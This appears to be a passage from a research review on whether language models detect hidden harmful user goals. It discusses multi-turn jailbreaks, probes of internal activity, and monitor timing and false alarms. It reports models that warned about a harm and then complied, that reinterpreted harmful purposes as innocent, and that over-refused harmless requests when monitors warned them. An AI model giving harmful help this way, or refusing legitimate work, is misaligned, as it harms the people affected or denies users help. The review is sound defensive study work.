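| GPT-4.1 | 49.0 | 37.2 | 30.3 | 0.384 |
| Qwen3-235B | 47.4 | 47.7 | 39.7 | 0.417 |

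The differences among the top three are small enough to be due to chance. GPT-4.1 graded all the answers, including its own, but it came fifth, so any bias in its own favour can't have been large.

The choice of conversations affected accuracy far more than the choice of model. Averaged over the six models, accuracy was 80.9% on the human-written jailbreaks, 57.0% on the partly automated conversations and 24.3% on Attack600, which Kim and colleagues rate as the most obscured. GPT-4.1's accuracy fell from 81.6% to 16.2% across these datasets. An overall score of 50% or 60% therefore depends as much on the mix of datasets as on the models.

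### Confidence in a wrong answer

The calibration error in the table is the average gap between a model's stated confidence and its accuracy, calculated after grouping its answers by confidence. A perfectly calibrated model would score zero. All of these models were overconfident, some badly. When Qwen stated a confidence of at least 0.90, it was wrong nearly half the time. Claude Sonnet 4 was the only model whose highest confidence was a good sign that an answer was correct, with 6.4% of its answers wrong at 0.95 or more.

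The models were also almost as confident on harder prompts as on easier ones. Their average confidence was 0.92 on the human-written jailbreaks and 0.84 on Attack600, a drop of eight percentage points, while their accuracy fell by more than fifty. (Elsewhere the paper gives the average accuracy on Attack600 as 34%, which still leaves a gap of 50 points between confidence and accuracy.) Kim and colleagues' rule of relying only on confident inferences would have let through many wrong answers from most of these models, especially where the goal was best hidden.

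The results on Attack600 may have little to do with hidden goals. Moore (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, found that models in general are most overconfident on difficult tests and often underconfident on easy ones, so one would expect similar results on any hard task.

*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) suggests a possible remedy. Models gave a clearly wrong answer close to zero confidence when a user supplied it, but their confidence could be as high as 60% when it appeared as their own. A monitor might therefore get a less inflated confidence estimate by presenting its guess about the user's goal to a fresh copy of the model as somebody else's. Nobody seems to have tried this on hidden goals.

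### Why longer conversations were easier

Kim and colleagues found that a goal was easier to find when it was spread over a longer conversation. Accuracy averaged 33% on the shortest quarter of the transcripts and 81% on the longest. Every model did best on conversations with at least seven user messages, where accuracy averaged 87%.

Their explanation is that attackers often restate the main goal in later messages. This makes sense for jailbreaks, since someone who wants harmful text from a model has to ask for it eventually. More messages also provide more evidence, as in the Bayesian example. But the three collections differ in many ways, and if the easy ones also contain more of the long conversations, the apparent effect of length may come from other differences between the collections. Comparing long and short conversations within each collection would settle this.

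The details are less reliable than the overall direction. The text describes conversations of five or six messages as the hardest, but the accompanying numbers show that those of three or four were harder for all six models. The paper gives a median length of 688 characters, which is inconsistent with its description of the shortest quarter as everything below 1,500. It even reports a weak negative correlation between length and accuracy across individual conversations. The result for seven or more messages is the most reliable part of the finding because it is large and holds for every model.

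The models in this test read finished conversations, including whatever the attacker admitted at the end, so their performance is not evidence that a monitor only has to wait for more of the conversation.

### What the results say about transfer

ObjexMT wasn't designed to measure transfer, and several of its features make it unsafe to conclude from its results that inferring hidden goals is a separate skill. The results seem to support that view because models that could interpret ordinary requests fairly well missed three quarters of the goals in the most obscured set.

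The most important difference is the prompt. The models were told that the transcript consisted of "jailbreak prompts" and instructed to work out the harmful request behind it, ignoring any role-play or disguise. They therefore started out certain that the user had a harmful goal, rather than with odds of one in 10,000, and only had to identify it. In a live chat, the main difficulty is realising that there might be a harmful goal at all, so a model could do well on ObjexMT and still never suspect a user in ordinary use.

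The lack of harmless conversations has a similar effect. ObjexMT can't measure false alarms, because every conversation in it had a sinister purpose. A model that saw such a purpose in everything would presumably name theft if given the niece's four questions, but it would lose no marks on ObjexMT for this tendency.

Both of these features make the task easier than real detection, yet the results on Attack600 were poor. Part of the reason may be the conversations themselves. Kim and colleagues rate their coherence as low, meaning that the harmful goal doesn't run consistently through the turns. When software expands one request into a conversation, the conversation can drift, and its text may then contain too little information for anybody to recover the original request. No human readers took the test, so we can't tell how many of the missed goals were recoverable.

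ObjexMT also didn't test models on goals that users state or pursue openly, so it can't show whether scores fall when the goal is hidden, which would be evidence of poor transfer. The results for camera glasses and phone logs showed that stating a goal in one's own words is hard even when nobody hides it, and some of the errors in ObjexMT probably come from that difficulty.

The models also had little opportunity to reason. They had to return only the objective and a confidence score, in a fixed format, and GPT-4.1 isn't a reasoning model. All six models date from 2025 and newer ones have superseded them, so their scores are a poor guide to what current models can do.

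The best evidence for the capability view is that models without special training in the task recovered 80.9% of the goals that people had tried to disguise in human-written jailbreaks. But these people were mostly trying to get past a refusal, not to keep their purpose secret. A jailbreak only works if the model produces the harmful answer, so the person writing it usually needs the model to understand what to produce, whereas the thief can get all the help they need from a model that never understands what the help is for.

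### Newer evidence

No one appears to have repeated ObjexMT with models from 2026. Some newer experiments avoid some of its weaknesses, but none avoids all of them.

*Same Outcome, Different Evidence* varies how explicit a request is while keeping its content the same, so it is better evidence than ObjexMT that obscurity itself makes a task harder to infer. But obscurity can't explain every failure to notice a hidden goal, because a user can hide a purpose behind entirely explicit questions.

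*Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) scatters the pieces of a harmful request through a long text and ends with a harmless-looking question that asks the model to combine them. Unlike ObjexMT's prompt, the question does not mention a harmful goal, so the model has to infer the objective before it can decide whether to refuse. The objective is hidden from anyone who reads only the question, but the user needs the model to find it, since the user gets nothing unless the model combines the pieces. That makes the task closer to intended recognition than to obstructed recognition, in which the actor works against the observer.

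*Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* comes closer to a controlled comparison of known and unknown mental states. A persuader tried to win over a target, and either was told what the target knew and wanted or had to find out. In the strictest version of the latter condition, humans persuaded better than OpenAI's o3 and asked about the target's knowledge and wishes more often, while o3 volunteered more information. The target wasn't trying to hide anything, so the study didn't test concealment, but it suggests that a model may fail to learn someone's goal because it doesn't ask.

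Miah and colleagues tested their two-sided reasoning method against seven kinds of multi-turn attack, and it reduced the attackers' success without much over-refusal. But they measured the defended model's behavior, and a model can withhold help without having identified the goal. They also acknowledge that attackers may find strategies that the method's eleven manipulation cues don't cover.

### An experiment that would measure transfer

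To measure transfer directly, researchers would need conversations that differ only in whether the user hides the goal. The same person should also pursue harmless goals both openly and secretly, because people have plenty of harmless reasons for being secretive. Otherwise, researchers couldn't separate the effect of hiding a goal from the effect of the goal being harmful.

| | User makes no effort to hide the goal | User hides the goal |
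|---|---|---|
| **Harmless goal** | A nephew is arranging to move his aunt into a care home | He makes the same arrangements but wants to keep the move private |
| **Harmful goal** | A nephew is after his aunt's savings and lets it show | He is after the savings and doesn't want the model to realise |

Comparing the columns shows how concealment affects models' ability to name the same goal. Comparing the rows shows whether models are worse at naming harmful goals in general, perhaps because their training makes them reluctant to accuse a user.

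People should write the conversations, since automated ones can drift from their objective. Each participant would play a part like the nephew's and chat with a model, without stating the goal outright in any of the four conditions. Afterwards, they would complete a task that requires the information they were meant to get. This task takes the place of reaching the destination in the map problems. Without it, participants could hide the goal perfectly by asking only about unrelated topics. In the hidden conditions, they would earn a bonus if observers failed to guess the goal.

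The models under test would then read the transcripts and list the user's possible goals, with a probability for each. The instructions shouldn't mention jailbreaks or harm. A second run could warn the models that some users hide their aims, and comparing the two runs would show how much of the difficulty comes from failing to become suspicious. Several judges, some of them human, should decide whether a listed goal matches the true one without knowing which model wrote the answer. The score would be the probability the model gave to the true goal, so listing many goals to be safe would bring no advantage. The same probabilities can be used to check calibration.

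Each conversation with a hidden harmful goal also needs a harmless counterpart, in which the user asks for the same information for an innocent reason. *Useless but Safe?* (2026) could supply some of the material, since it has 398 queries that look harmful but come from users with harmless purposes. Fourteen models met between 10.5% and 37.6% of these users' needs in their first reply, and between 25.1% and 72.1% when the user explained the purpose at the start. The explanations made the models more helpful, but a user with a harmful goal could give the same ones, so the experiment should include such cases.

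Human readers should see the same transcripts, because a lower score on hidden goals has two possible causes. The model may be missing evidence that is there, or the user may have removed the evidence. If $A$ is the average score, the useful quantity is how much more the model loses than people do:

$$\text{excess loss} = \left(A^{\text{model}}_{\text{open}} - A^{\text{model}}_{\text{hidden}}\right) - \left(A^{\text{human}}_{\text{open}} - A^{\text{human}}_{\text{hidden}}\right)$$

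Suppose a model scores 80 on open goals and 50 on hidden ones, while people score 85 and 60. The model loses 30 points and people lose 25, so the model's excess loss, the part that reflects a weakness people don't share, is only five points. If people scored 85 and 80 instead, the excess loss would be 25 points, which would strongly support the view that inferring hidden goals is a separate skill. An excess loss of zero would be harder to interpret, because people sometimes misread concealed goals too, and both may be missing the same evidence.

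The experiment would need only about 400 conversations in each of two conditions to detect a ten-point difference between them if about half the answers are right, and fewer if the pairs are well matched. Researchers could test successive models from one family on the same transcripts to see whether the excess loss shrinks as general ability grows. They would have to keep the transcripts private, since a model trained on them could recognise the conversations instead of inferring the goals.

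## Whether models act on the intent they infer

An experiment like that would show what models can infer when asked for the user's goal. In ordinary use, a model's reply is the only visible sign of what it inferred, because nobody asks it for the user's goal.

Guo, Xu and Ritter (2026) show in *Investigating and Alleviating Harm Amplification in LLM Interactions* how little a reply can reveal. They wrote plans for users with a harmful goal. The plans averaged about four steps, such as supplying information about a target, asking for a draft and then refining it. In one condition, the user stated the whole objective in a single message. In the other, a language model played the user and followed the plan step by step. A classifier then judged whether the assistant had given harmful help in each of 132 scenarios.

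| Harmful help, per cent of scenarios | Objective stated in one message | Objective pursued over a conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.85 | 86.36 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.76 | 42.42 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.00 | 14.39 |

When the goal came in pieces, a model could have failed to infer it, inferred it without judging it harmful, or judged it harmful and helped anyway. The transcript might look the same in all three cases, and Guo and colleagues did not measure what the assistants inferred. The single message can't test inference either, because it states the goal outright.

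Some of the conversations were poorly disguised. In the paper's example, the user asks in the second message for a false identity that would appeal to a particular teenager. An assistant could object to that message without inferring a longer plan. A conversation also gives the assistant more chances to say something harmful than a single message does.

### Measuring understanding and harmful help separately

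In *Same Outcome, Different Evidence*, Jiang and colleagues report two rates for each test. The attack success rate is the share of harmful attempts in which the model gives harmful help. The understanding rate is the share of replies that identify the harmful task and treat it as the task being answered. A refusal that names the task counts as understanding, and so does a safe alternative. A reply that only translates or analyses the wording does not count, even if it gets the meaning right.

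The researchers gave six models 105 harmful tasks, in plain English and in several formats that obscure the request. The table shows results for three of the models and three of the formats, giving the understanding rate first and then the attack success rate, both as percentages.

| Format | GPT-4o | Gemini 3 Flash | DeepSeek V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain English | 100.0 / 0.0 | 99.0 / 1.9 | 100.0 / 1.0 |
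| Compressed wording | 15.2 / 2.9 | 72.4 / 56.2 | 24.8 / 9.5 |
| Encoded text | 96.2 / 2.9 | 100.0 / 1.9 | 68.6 / 6.7 |
| Formal notation | 94.3 / 52.4 | 88.6 / 49.5 | 87.6 / 56.2 |

GPT-4o gave 3 harmful replies out of 105 with compressed wording and 3 out of 105 with encoded text, an attack success rate of 2.9% for each. But it understood only 16 of the compressed requests, compared with 101 of the encoded ones. Across the whole study, only 17 of 6,300 replies gave harmful help without showing understanding, so GPT-4o probably understood the requests it helped with in both formats. If so, it helped with 3 of the 16 compressed requests it understood and 3 of the 101 encoded ones, though three replies per format are too few for a firm comparison. The low attack success rate for compressed wording is less reassuring than the same rate for encoded text, because it mostly reflects GPT-4o's failure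 to understand the requests.

When tasks were written in formal notation, GPT-4o understood nearly all of them and gave harmful help more than half the time. It gave no harmful help when the same tasks were in plain English. Failure to identify the task can't explain most of the harmful help it gave with formal notation.

Clearer English wording improved all six models' understanding of the compressed requests, but it increased harmful help in only some of them. So models did not always refuse the requests they understood, and confusion was not the only thing preventing harmful help.

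The understanding rate depends on how a judge reads each reply, and the judges disagreed. The scoring model judged that Qwen3-Max understood 41.0% of the compressed requests, while two human readers put the figure at 24.8% and 6.7%. For GPT-4o, the readers' figures of 21.0% and 13.3% were close to the automatic score, so its low understanding seems real. Human readers checked only the compressed format. The two Claude models returned blocked or empty output for every encoded request, which counts as neither understanding nor harm.

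Models may give harmful help without understanding the user's purpose much more often in conversations like the thief's, where the wording is clear and only the purpose is left unstated.

### Which step fails

A model can identify a task without recognizing that it is harmful. Fu and colleagues tested for this failure in *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* by scattering the pieces of a harmful request through a text. When the request appeared whole in a short text, the 15 models avoided fulfilling it every time. When they had to assemble it from pieces, they avoided fulfilling it 52% to 60% of the time on average, depending on how the pieces fitted together. In the longest texts, the average was between 40% and 45%.

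The models had little trouble putting the pieces together. Fu and colleagues also split up harmless objectives in the same way. With the longest texts and the most demanding arrangement of pieces, GPT-OSS-20B reconstructed all the harmless objectives but avoided fulfilling only 40% of the harmful ones.

They then sorted GPT-OSS-20B's answers by what its written reasoning contained, at three levels of reasoning effort:

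| Reasoning effort | Safe answer | Did not recognise the harm | Warned about the harm but complied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 7% | 72.7% | 20.3% |
| Medium | 60% | 21.7% | 17.7% |
| High | 76% | 13.0% | 10.0% |

When models failed at low reasoning effort, it was usually in judging the goal, after inferring it and before deciding what to do. More reasoning removed most of those failures, but it was less effective at preventing models from warning the user and then complying anyway. Such responses made up about a fifth of the unsafe answers at low effort and over two fifths at high effort.

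By contrast, *When Models Outthink Their Safety* (Mao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that reasoning models usually recognised the risk in requests they went on to answer unsafely. The study tested models on 2,000 prompts from the public WildJailbreak collection and had another model check whether their reasoning identified the risk. The reasoning had identified it in nearly 80% of the unsafe cases analysed, and in 93.7% of DeepSeek-R1's. In every model, more than 55% of the failures that followed a recognised risk came from deciding that a warning was enough. Another 37% to 41% came from reinterpreting the user's purpose as innocent, for example by supposing that someone who asked how to build a bomb might be a student.

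Looking for an innocent explanation can lead a model to the right answer, as it does in the niece example. It goes wrong when the model treats a possible explanation as a probable one, or when the answer would be dangerous in anyone's hands, such as working instructions for a bomb, which even a real student doesn't need.

The two results probably differ because the prompts do. Mao and colleagues gave their models each request in a single prompt, whereas Fu and colleagues' models had to piece the request together. Recognition may be the weaker step when a model has more to infer. If so, Fu and colleagues' result is the better guide to a goal spread over many messages. The studies also used different models and sorting methods, so this explanation is only a guess.

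Follow-through also depends heavily on the subject. *Unpredictable Safety* (2026) measured how often open-weight models identified something as wrong yet gave guidance on it when the question was put in practical terms. The rate ranged from 4% for trafficking to 79% for surveillance. Differences in what safety training covers might explain that range, which a general lack of understanding wouldn't produce.

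### Reading intent from a model's internal activity

Written reasoning is an incomplete record of what a model computes, and many models answer without writing any. Probes offer a more direct look. As a model processes a message, each layer represents each token as a list of numbers, often several thousand long. A *linear* probe multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results. If $\mathbf{h}$ is the list, $\mathbf{w}$ the weights and $b$ a constant, one common version gives

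$$P(\text{harmful} \mid \mathbf{h}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbf{h} + b)}}$$

Researchers record $\mathbf{h}$ for messages whose labels they know, fit the probe's weights without changing the model, and test the probe on new messages. The weights define a direction in the space of possible activity, and the probe measures how far the model's activity lies along it. Researchers keep the probe this simple so that it can't do the inference itself.

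Kwon's study of people who share finished projects carefully controlled for wording. The messages in each pair ended in the same words, such as an announcement that a birdhouse was finished, and differed only in the opening, which said either that the sender was proud of the project or that they wanted to hear its flaws. Kwon trained a probe on seven phrasings of each intent and tested it on an eighth. The probe scored 100% in all six models, while a classifier that only counted words scored 48%, no better than guessing. When the sender's wish was only implied by context, such as a present for a parent or a piece for a portfolio, the probe scored 87% to 95%. The word-count classifier scored 65% on that version, so wording could explain some of the probe's success there.

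Three of the six models nevertheless offered unwanted feedback to 35–43% of the people who wanted recognition. To test whether the information could affect the reply, Kwon *steered* these models as they wrote, shifting their internal activity along a direction closely related to the intent. The share of replies that respected the sender's wish rose from 57–65% to 85–98%. Kwon also tried shifts of the same size in random directions on two models, and none had as large an effect.

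However, in two of the models, steering also suppressed most of the criticism that other senders had explicitly asked for. An ordinary instruction worked almost as well as steering in the model where Kwon compared them, but a vague instruction to consider what the person was looking for backfired, lowering the share from 65% to 45%. Prompting a model to think about the user's intent may therefore not be enough to make it act on that intent.

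Harmful requests can also be detected from a model's internal activations. Llorente-Saguer (2026), in *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, fitted probes to 12 small models, using 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts for each probe. Given one new prompt of each kind, the probes ranked the harmful one higher about 98% of the time. They did just as well on versions that other developers had altered to stop the models refusing, so a model can represent harm without being disposed to refuse.

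Unaltered models can also give harmful answers despite such a signal, as happened with 62 of 200 harmful prompts in *SafeDepth*. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) reports that in reasoning models that do badly on safety tests, the score from a probe for refusal is high during the reasoning, then drops abruptly at the end.

One possible reason is that refusal draws on only part of what a model represents. In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) swapped parts of the internal activity between the requests in 42 matched pairs to see which parts changed the model's decision. In OLMo-3, an open model, judgements of right and wrong depended on a broad set of moral information, but refusal depended mainly on a narrow signal of harm. If a conversation were wrong in a way this signal didn't reflect, better moral understanding might not change the reply. This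 isn't true of every model, since Llama's refusals drew on broader moral content. But even in Llama-3.1-8B, the directions for harmfulness and refusal diverge in the late layers, according to *HARC* (2026).

### How the signal changes during a conversation

Most of these probes are applied to single requests, so they don't show whether a model represents harm that emerges only over several messages. In *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks*, Husieva and Alvarez (2026) looked for such a representation in three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They compared conversations with harmful goals, generated by three automated methods and lasting up to ten turns, with conversations that had harmless goals. They then measured how well a direction in each model's activity separated the two sets at early, middle and late stages.

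The separation was weak early on and became much stronger later. It was strongest when the model had the full conversation. Removing the earlier messages or fitting the whole exchange into one message generally weakened it. The signal therefore depended on more than the wording of the latest message, which suggests that these models combine evidence across turns.

Husieva and Alvarez also computed a direction from the difference between successful and failed attacks, as a rough stand-in for refusal. This direction was only weakly related to harmfulness, so they infer that multi-turn attacks don't work by suppressing the model's internal representation of harm.

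That may be right, but Husieva and Alvarez mention a simpler explanation, which is that later messages may just state the harmful aim more explicitly. The conversation would then be easier for a probe to classify late on for the same reason it would be for a human reader, and the model would have inferred nothing early enough to be useful. They also didn't alter the models' activity, so they can't say whether the signal influenced the replies.

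An earlier study seems to conflict with this. In *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks*, Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues (2025) found that as a conversation went on, a Llama model's representation of its own final reply moved towards the region typical of harmless text. But they looked at the model's reply, while Husieva and Alvarez mostly looked at the user's message, so both findings can be true of one conversation. The thief's questions might look suspicious together while each reply, taken alone, remains an answer the model would give anyone. Bullwinkel and colleagues studied only five hand-made attacks on one model, so the contrast needs more testing.

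### What a successful probe proves

A probe can score well without detecting intent. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, trained probes that were more than 98% accurate on prompts from the same collections as their training data. On unfamiliar collections, some of the probes missed nearly every harmful prompt. Classifiers that counted words and short phrases did almost as well as the probes on the familiar collections, which suggests that the probes had learned little more than vocabulary and phrasing.

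Wang and colleagues tested the probes by replacing the harmful content of each prompt while keeping its form, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. The probes still classified most of these prompts as harmful. Rewording the same harmless content removed most of the errors, which showed that the probes had learned the usual form of dangerous requests.

Llorente-Saguer found a similar problem. In one standard collection, all the harmful prompts ended in a full stop, while the harmless prompts from another source mostly didn't, so punctuation alone would have separated them almost perfectly. After Llorente-Saguer removed the punctuation, the probes still worked on three collections they had not been trained on. Probes for harm can therefore generalise, but whether they do depends on the data and on how researchers read the model's internal activity. Two ways of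 reading the same layer gave directions 73 degrees apart, and both detected harm well, so it would be misleading to describe either direction as the single place where a model represents whether a request is harmful.

Even a probe that responds to meaning shows only that the information is available. To learn whether the model uses it, researchers have to change the model's internal activity and see whether the reply changes, as Kwon and Reblitz-Richardson did. For example, a probe in Kwon's work could also tell whether a sender wanted a problem heard or solved, with 71% to 86% accuracy, but steering along that direction had no more effect than steering along random ones.

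A probe trained on openly harmful prompts may also detect dangerous content rather than a user's goal, which would make it useless for identifying the thief, whose questions contain no such content. No probe could tell the niece from the thief if they sent exactly the same messages, so the follow-through view can only explain failures in conversations where the text contains some evidence of the goal. A version of Kwon's paired messages in which an early remark reveals a harmful purpose and the later questions are identical would test this view directly, but none of these studies includes one.

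### Stating a belief and using it

Theory-of-mind researchers knew about the gap between having information and using it before anyone looked for it in misuse. *SimpleToM* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) uses short stories in which a character lacks a crucial piece of information. In one, reproduced in *A formal definition and meta-model for a machine theory of mind* (2026), a can of Pringles contains mouldy chips, and Mary picks it up in the supermarket and walks to the cashier. The model has to say whether Mary is aware of the mould, whether she will pay or report it, and, once she has paid, whether that was reasonable. Anyone who answers the first question correctly should find the other two easy, but Gu and colleagues found a "jarring gap" between the 2024 frontier models' performance on the first question and on the others.

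Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026), in *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, repeated the test with three smaller models. Llama-3.1-8B answered 99.4% of the questions about awareness correctly, but only 28.9% of those about behaviour and 26.2% of those about whether the behaviour was reasonable. Each question had two options, so guessing would have scored 50%. The model systematically gave answers that would make sense only if Mary knew about the mould, even though it could correctly identify what she knew.

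A reminder about the character's mental state raised the behaviour score to 63.2%, so much of the failure was avoidable without new training. But help with one question didn't always carry over to the next. Worked examples raised Llama's behaviour score to 66.0% but lowered its reasonableness score to 14.0%. Saxena and colleagues also point out that such an improvement doesn't prove the model already had all the necessary knowledge, since a reminder makes the problem easier.

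*DialToM* (2026) cites RecToM as a second test in which frontier models track mental states but fail to act on them, and in *BASIS* (2026) models generally did better on tasks when they explicitly used the mental states they had inferred. But the gap isn't inevitable, since in Slater and colleagues' tasks GPT-5 did about as well at producing false beliefs as at answering questions about them.

Guo and colleagues tested something close to a reminder for misuse. A separate classifier read the conversation so far, and the assistant received a warning whenever the classifier flagged a message. With the most effective classifier they tried, Llama's harmful help fell from 86.36% to 29.55% of scenarios, but its refusals of harmless requests rose from 8.90% to 55.48%. TrajSafe, a small monitor that Guo and colleagues trained for the purpose, reduced harmful help to 9.85% and raised those refusals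 only to 11.64%. TrajSafe read the same conversations as the assistant, so the text contained enough evidence to act on.

These results don't show why Llama gave so much harmful help without a monitor. The warnings contained both a judgement about the conversation and instructions for responding, so they would have worked whether Llama had missed the user's goal or ignored it. A better test, based on the SimpleToM reminder, would be to ask a copy of the assistant what the user wants, then add its answer to the conversation without further instruction. If the answer was right and harmful help fell, the assistant could already infer the goal but wasn't using it.

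## How early hidden intent can be detected, and at what cost in false alarms

Even a model that acts on everything it infers can't detect a hidden goal until the conversation contains evidence of it. If a harmless user and a thief open with the same questions, those questions can't distinguish them, so late detection doesn't indicate a flaw in the detector.

### How long two goals can look the same

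*Goal Recognition Design* (Keren, Gal and Karpas, 2014) measures this shared opening for a whole environment. Its *worst-case distinctiveness* is the largest number of steps an actor can take while still on a shortest path to each of two different goals. In the paper's airport example, passengers can walk straight ahead for four steps before they have to turn towards the domestic or the international gates, so the worst-case distinctiveness is 4.

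The airport can also change its layout. One well-placed barrier makes passengers choose a side immediately, which reduces the number to 0 without lengthening anybody's shortest route. But a single barrier only works if passengers take shortest routes. When Keren, Gal and Karpas (2019) allowed detours of up to two steps, the number rose from 4 to 6 and the single barrier no longer reduced it. It took three barriers to reduce it to 0.

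Conversations resemble the airport with detours because extra questions take little effort. A chatbot's closest equivalent to a barrier is asking the user what the information is for.

Most work on early detection aims to flag harmful conversations as soon as possible. *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations* (2026) describes the usual rule, which is to score the risk at every turn and raise an alert the first time the score passes a threshold. Checking every turn gives a monitor more chances to flag a harmless conversation. If it wrongly flagged 1% of harmless messages, and its mistakes were independent, a harmless conversation of 20 messages would have an 18% chance of at least one flag. The real figure would be lower because mistakes within one conversation tend to be correlated, but the false-positive rate per conversation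 can still be much higher than the rate per message.

Some classifiers find signs of hidden intent in the first few turns. In *Evolving and Detecting Multi-Turn Deception using Geometric Signatures* (2026), a classifier that read only three turns wrongly flagged 11% of the control conversations. The paper gives two figures for the share of deceptive conversations it caught, 80% and 89%.

*PsychoPass* (2026) reports its results as an AUC, the area under a curve that plots detections against false alarms. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen conversation from the group to be detected scores higher than one from the comparison group, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The method scored 0.70 with six turns and about 0.65 with four, while a defence based on the content of the messages fell to chance. *PsychoPass* compared attacks that succeeded with attacks that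 failed, so its early scores may indicate which attacks will work, but not which users are harmless.

### The harm window

An alert can also come too early. Pramod and colleagues argue that a monitor which stops an AI agent at the first message is merely disruptive, while one that reacts after the harm is done is useless. For each harmful conversation, they define a *harm window*:

$$W = [E,\; O_{\text{exec}}]$$

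$E$ is the first message in which the assistant commits to an action that is harmful in itself. $O_{\text{exec}}$ is the point at which the assistant carries out the overall goal. A monitor gets credit only if its first flag comes no earlier than $E$ and no later than $O_{\text{exec}}$.

In one example, an assistant with access to email drafts a message meant to trick a company's staff into sending their passwords. The window opens only at message 25, when the assistant commits to sending the draft, because an unsent draft harms nobody. It closes at message 68, when the assistant emails the company's financial data to an outsider. Most windows are much shorter, with a median of 10 messages.

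The main test has 582 harmful and 583 harmless task sequences. A language model played the assistant and invented the results of its actions, so no real system was involved. Pramod and colleagues compared 17 monitor configurations, which differed in how much of the conversation they read and what they judged. Each was allowed to flag at most 10% of the harmless conversations.

The table shows three of the monitors on five of the models that ran them. One monitor reads a single assistant message at a time and judges the action in it. The other two read the whole history so far. One of these judges the purpose of the tasks taken together, and the other judges the assistant's current action.

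| Model used as monitor | AUC: single message | AUC: history, purpose | AUC: history, action | First flag in window: single message | First flag in window: history, purpose | First flag in window: history, action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-2B | 0.863 | 0.941 | 0.901 | 43% | 34% | 47% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.930 | 0.963 | 0.953 | 38% | 30% | 52% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 0.909 | 0.961 | 0.953 | 35% | 15% | 46% |
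| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.904 | 0.968 | 0.966 | 40% | 22% | 43% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.935 | 0.968 | 0.966 | 41% | 30% | 49% |

The monitor that judged purpose from the whole history had a higher AUC than the single-message monitor on all nine models that ran both, by 0.033 to 0.089. These two monitors also differ in what they judge, so the action monitor is a fairer comparison with the single-message monitor. Its AUC was also higher than the single-message monitor's on all nine models, by 0.023 to 0.066.

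The single-message scores are surprisingly high for a test of goals spread over many steps, so many of the harmful sequences evidently contain a step that looks bad without context, as the password email does. The thief's conversation has no such step. The sequences closest to it are the 70, out of 582 harmful ones, in which the model that labelled the windows found no action that was harmful in itself. The timing results leave these out because they have no window.

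### Why the first flags came early

AUC uses the highest score anywhere in the conversation, so it doesn't measure when the score rose. The monitors did much worse on timing. In the comparison across models, none placed its first flag in the window more than 56% of the time. Model size made little difference. In the Qwen3.5 rows, a model more than ten times larger improved the action monitor by only five percentage points.

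Even these figures are inflated, because Pramod and colleagues picked the best threshold after seeing the results. On a larger set of harmful conversations, 43% of the first flags from the action monitor running on Gemma fell within the window. With a threshold fixed in advance, the share dropped to 21%, and for the purpose monitor it was 4%.

Nearly all the badly timed flags were early. The purpose monitor often flagged the user's request one message before the assistant agreed to it, which counted as a miss. Moving those flags to the assistant's next message raised the monitor's score on the larger set from 17% to 41%. The researchers examined 21 early flags from three monitors. Eighteen were on preparation, such as drafting a deceptive message or searching for someone's login details, two were on steps that arguably should have been labelled harmful, and one had no basis.

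So the monitors performed better than their scores suggest. Whether a flag on preparation is a mistake depends on how many harmless users prepare in the same way. Some of the harmless sequences open with almost the same request as a harmful one, but they are ordinary tasks rather than the same tasks done for an innocent purpose. In a check on 50 harmful sequences and their harmless counterparts, the purpose monitor reached an AUC of about 0.88 after eight messages, or roughly two user requests. The AUC at that stage would probably be much lower if the harmless users made the same requests for innocent reasons.

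Pramod and colleagues also warn that good results on their benchmark don't show that a monitor can withstand a deliberate adversary. One model wrote all the conversations knowing the harmful goal, although hiding the goal from it in a trial run barely changed the early detection score.

### Judging the purpose or the action

The two whole-history monitors differed most on refusals. Pramod and colleagues copied 548 of the harmful conversations up to the assistant's first harmful commitment and replaced that commitment with a refusal. On nine models, the purpose monitor flagged 82% to 99% of these conversations. It usually gave the refusal itself a suspicion score of 8 or 9 out of 10, apparently because a refusal to help with fraud confirms that someone wanted that help. The action monitor almost never flagged the refusal, but on most models it had already flagged 28% to 48% of the conversations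 for earlier steps.

Pramod and colleagues count all these flags as false alarms because the assistant did nothing harmful. That is right if the monitor is meant to stop harmful actions, but if it is meant to find users with harmful goals, most of these flags are correct, because the user was still trying to get the harmful task done. A company has to decide which purpose its monitor serves before it can calculate its false-positive rate.

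Judging the action works clearly better when the harmful instruction comes from a source other than the user, such as an email the agent reads. With Gemma, the purpose monitor's AUC fell to 0.52 on such attacks, while the action monitor's was 0.985. The harmless conversations in that test contained the same malicious instructions, which the assistant had ignored, so a monitor that judged the whole conversation had little basis for telling them from the harmful ones.

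The advantage is smaller in chat, where the only action is the reply. *Innocent Panels, Hateful Stories* (2026) studies picture stories in which each image looks innocent but the sequence is hateful. Checking one image at a time misses the hate, so the paper recommends judging the accumulated meaning of the user's requests before generating the next picture. This method had high recall and very few false positives. But a hateful story can be recognized by reading it in order, whereas the thief's conversation still looks like the niece's even when it is finished.

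### What a false-positive rate means when misuse is rare

A benchmark with equal numbers of harmful and harmless conversations hides how often a flag would be wrong in practice. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one conversation in 10,000 is harmful and that a monitor detects 80% of the harmful ones. If $p$ is the share of harmful conversations, $d$ the detection rate and $f$ the false-positive rate, the share of flags that are correct is

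$$\frac{d\,p}{d\,p + f\,(1-p)}$$

In a million conversations, 100 are harmful and the monitor catches 80 of them. The number of innocent users it flags depends on $f$:

| False-positive rate | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 80 | 99,990 | about 1 in 1,250 |
| 1% | 80 | 9,999 | about 1 in 126 |
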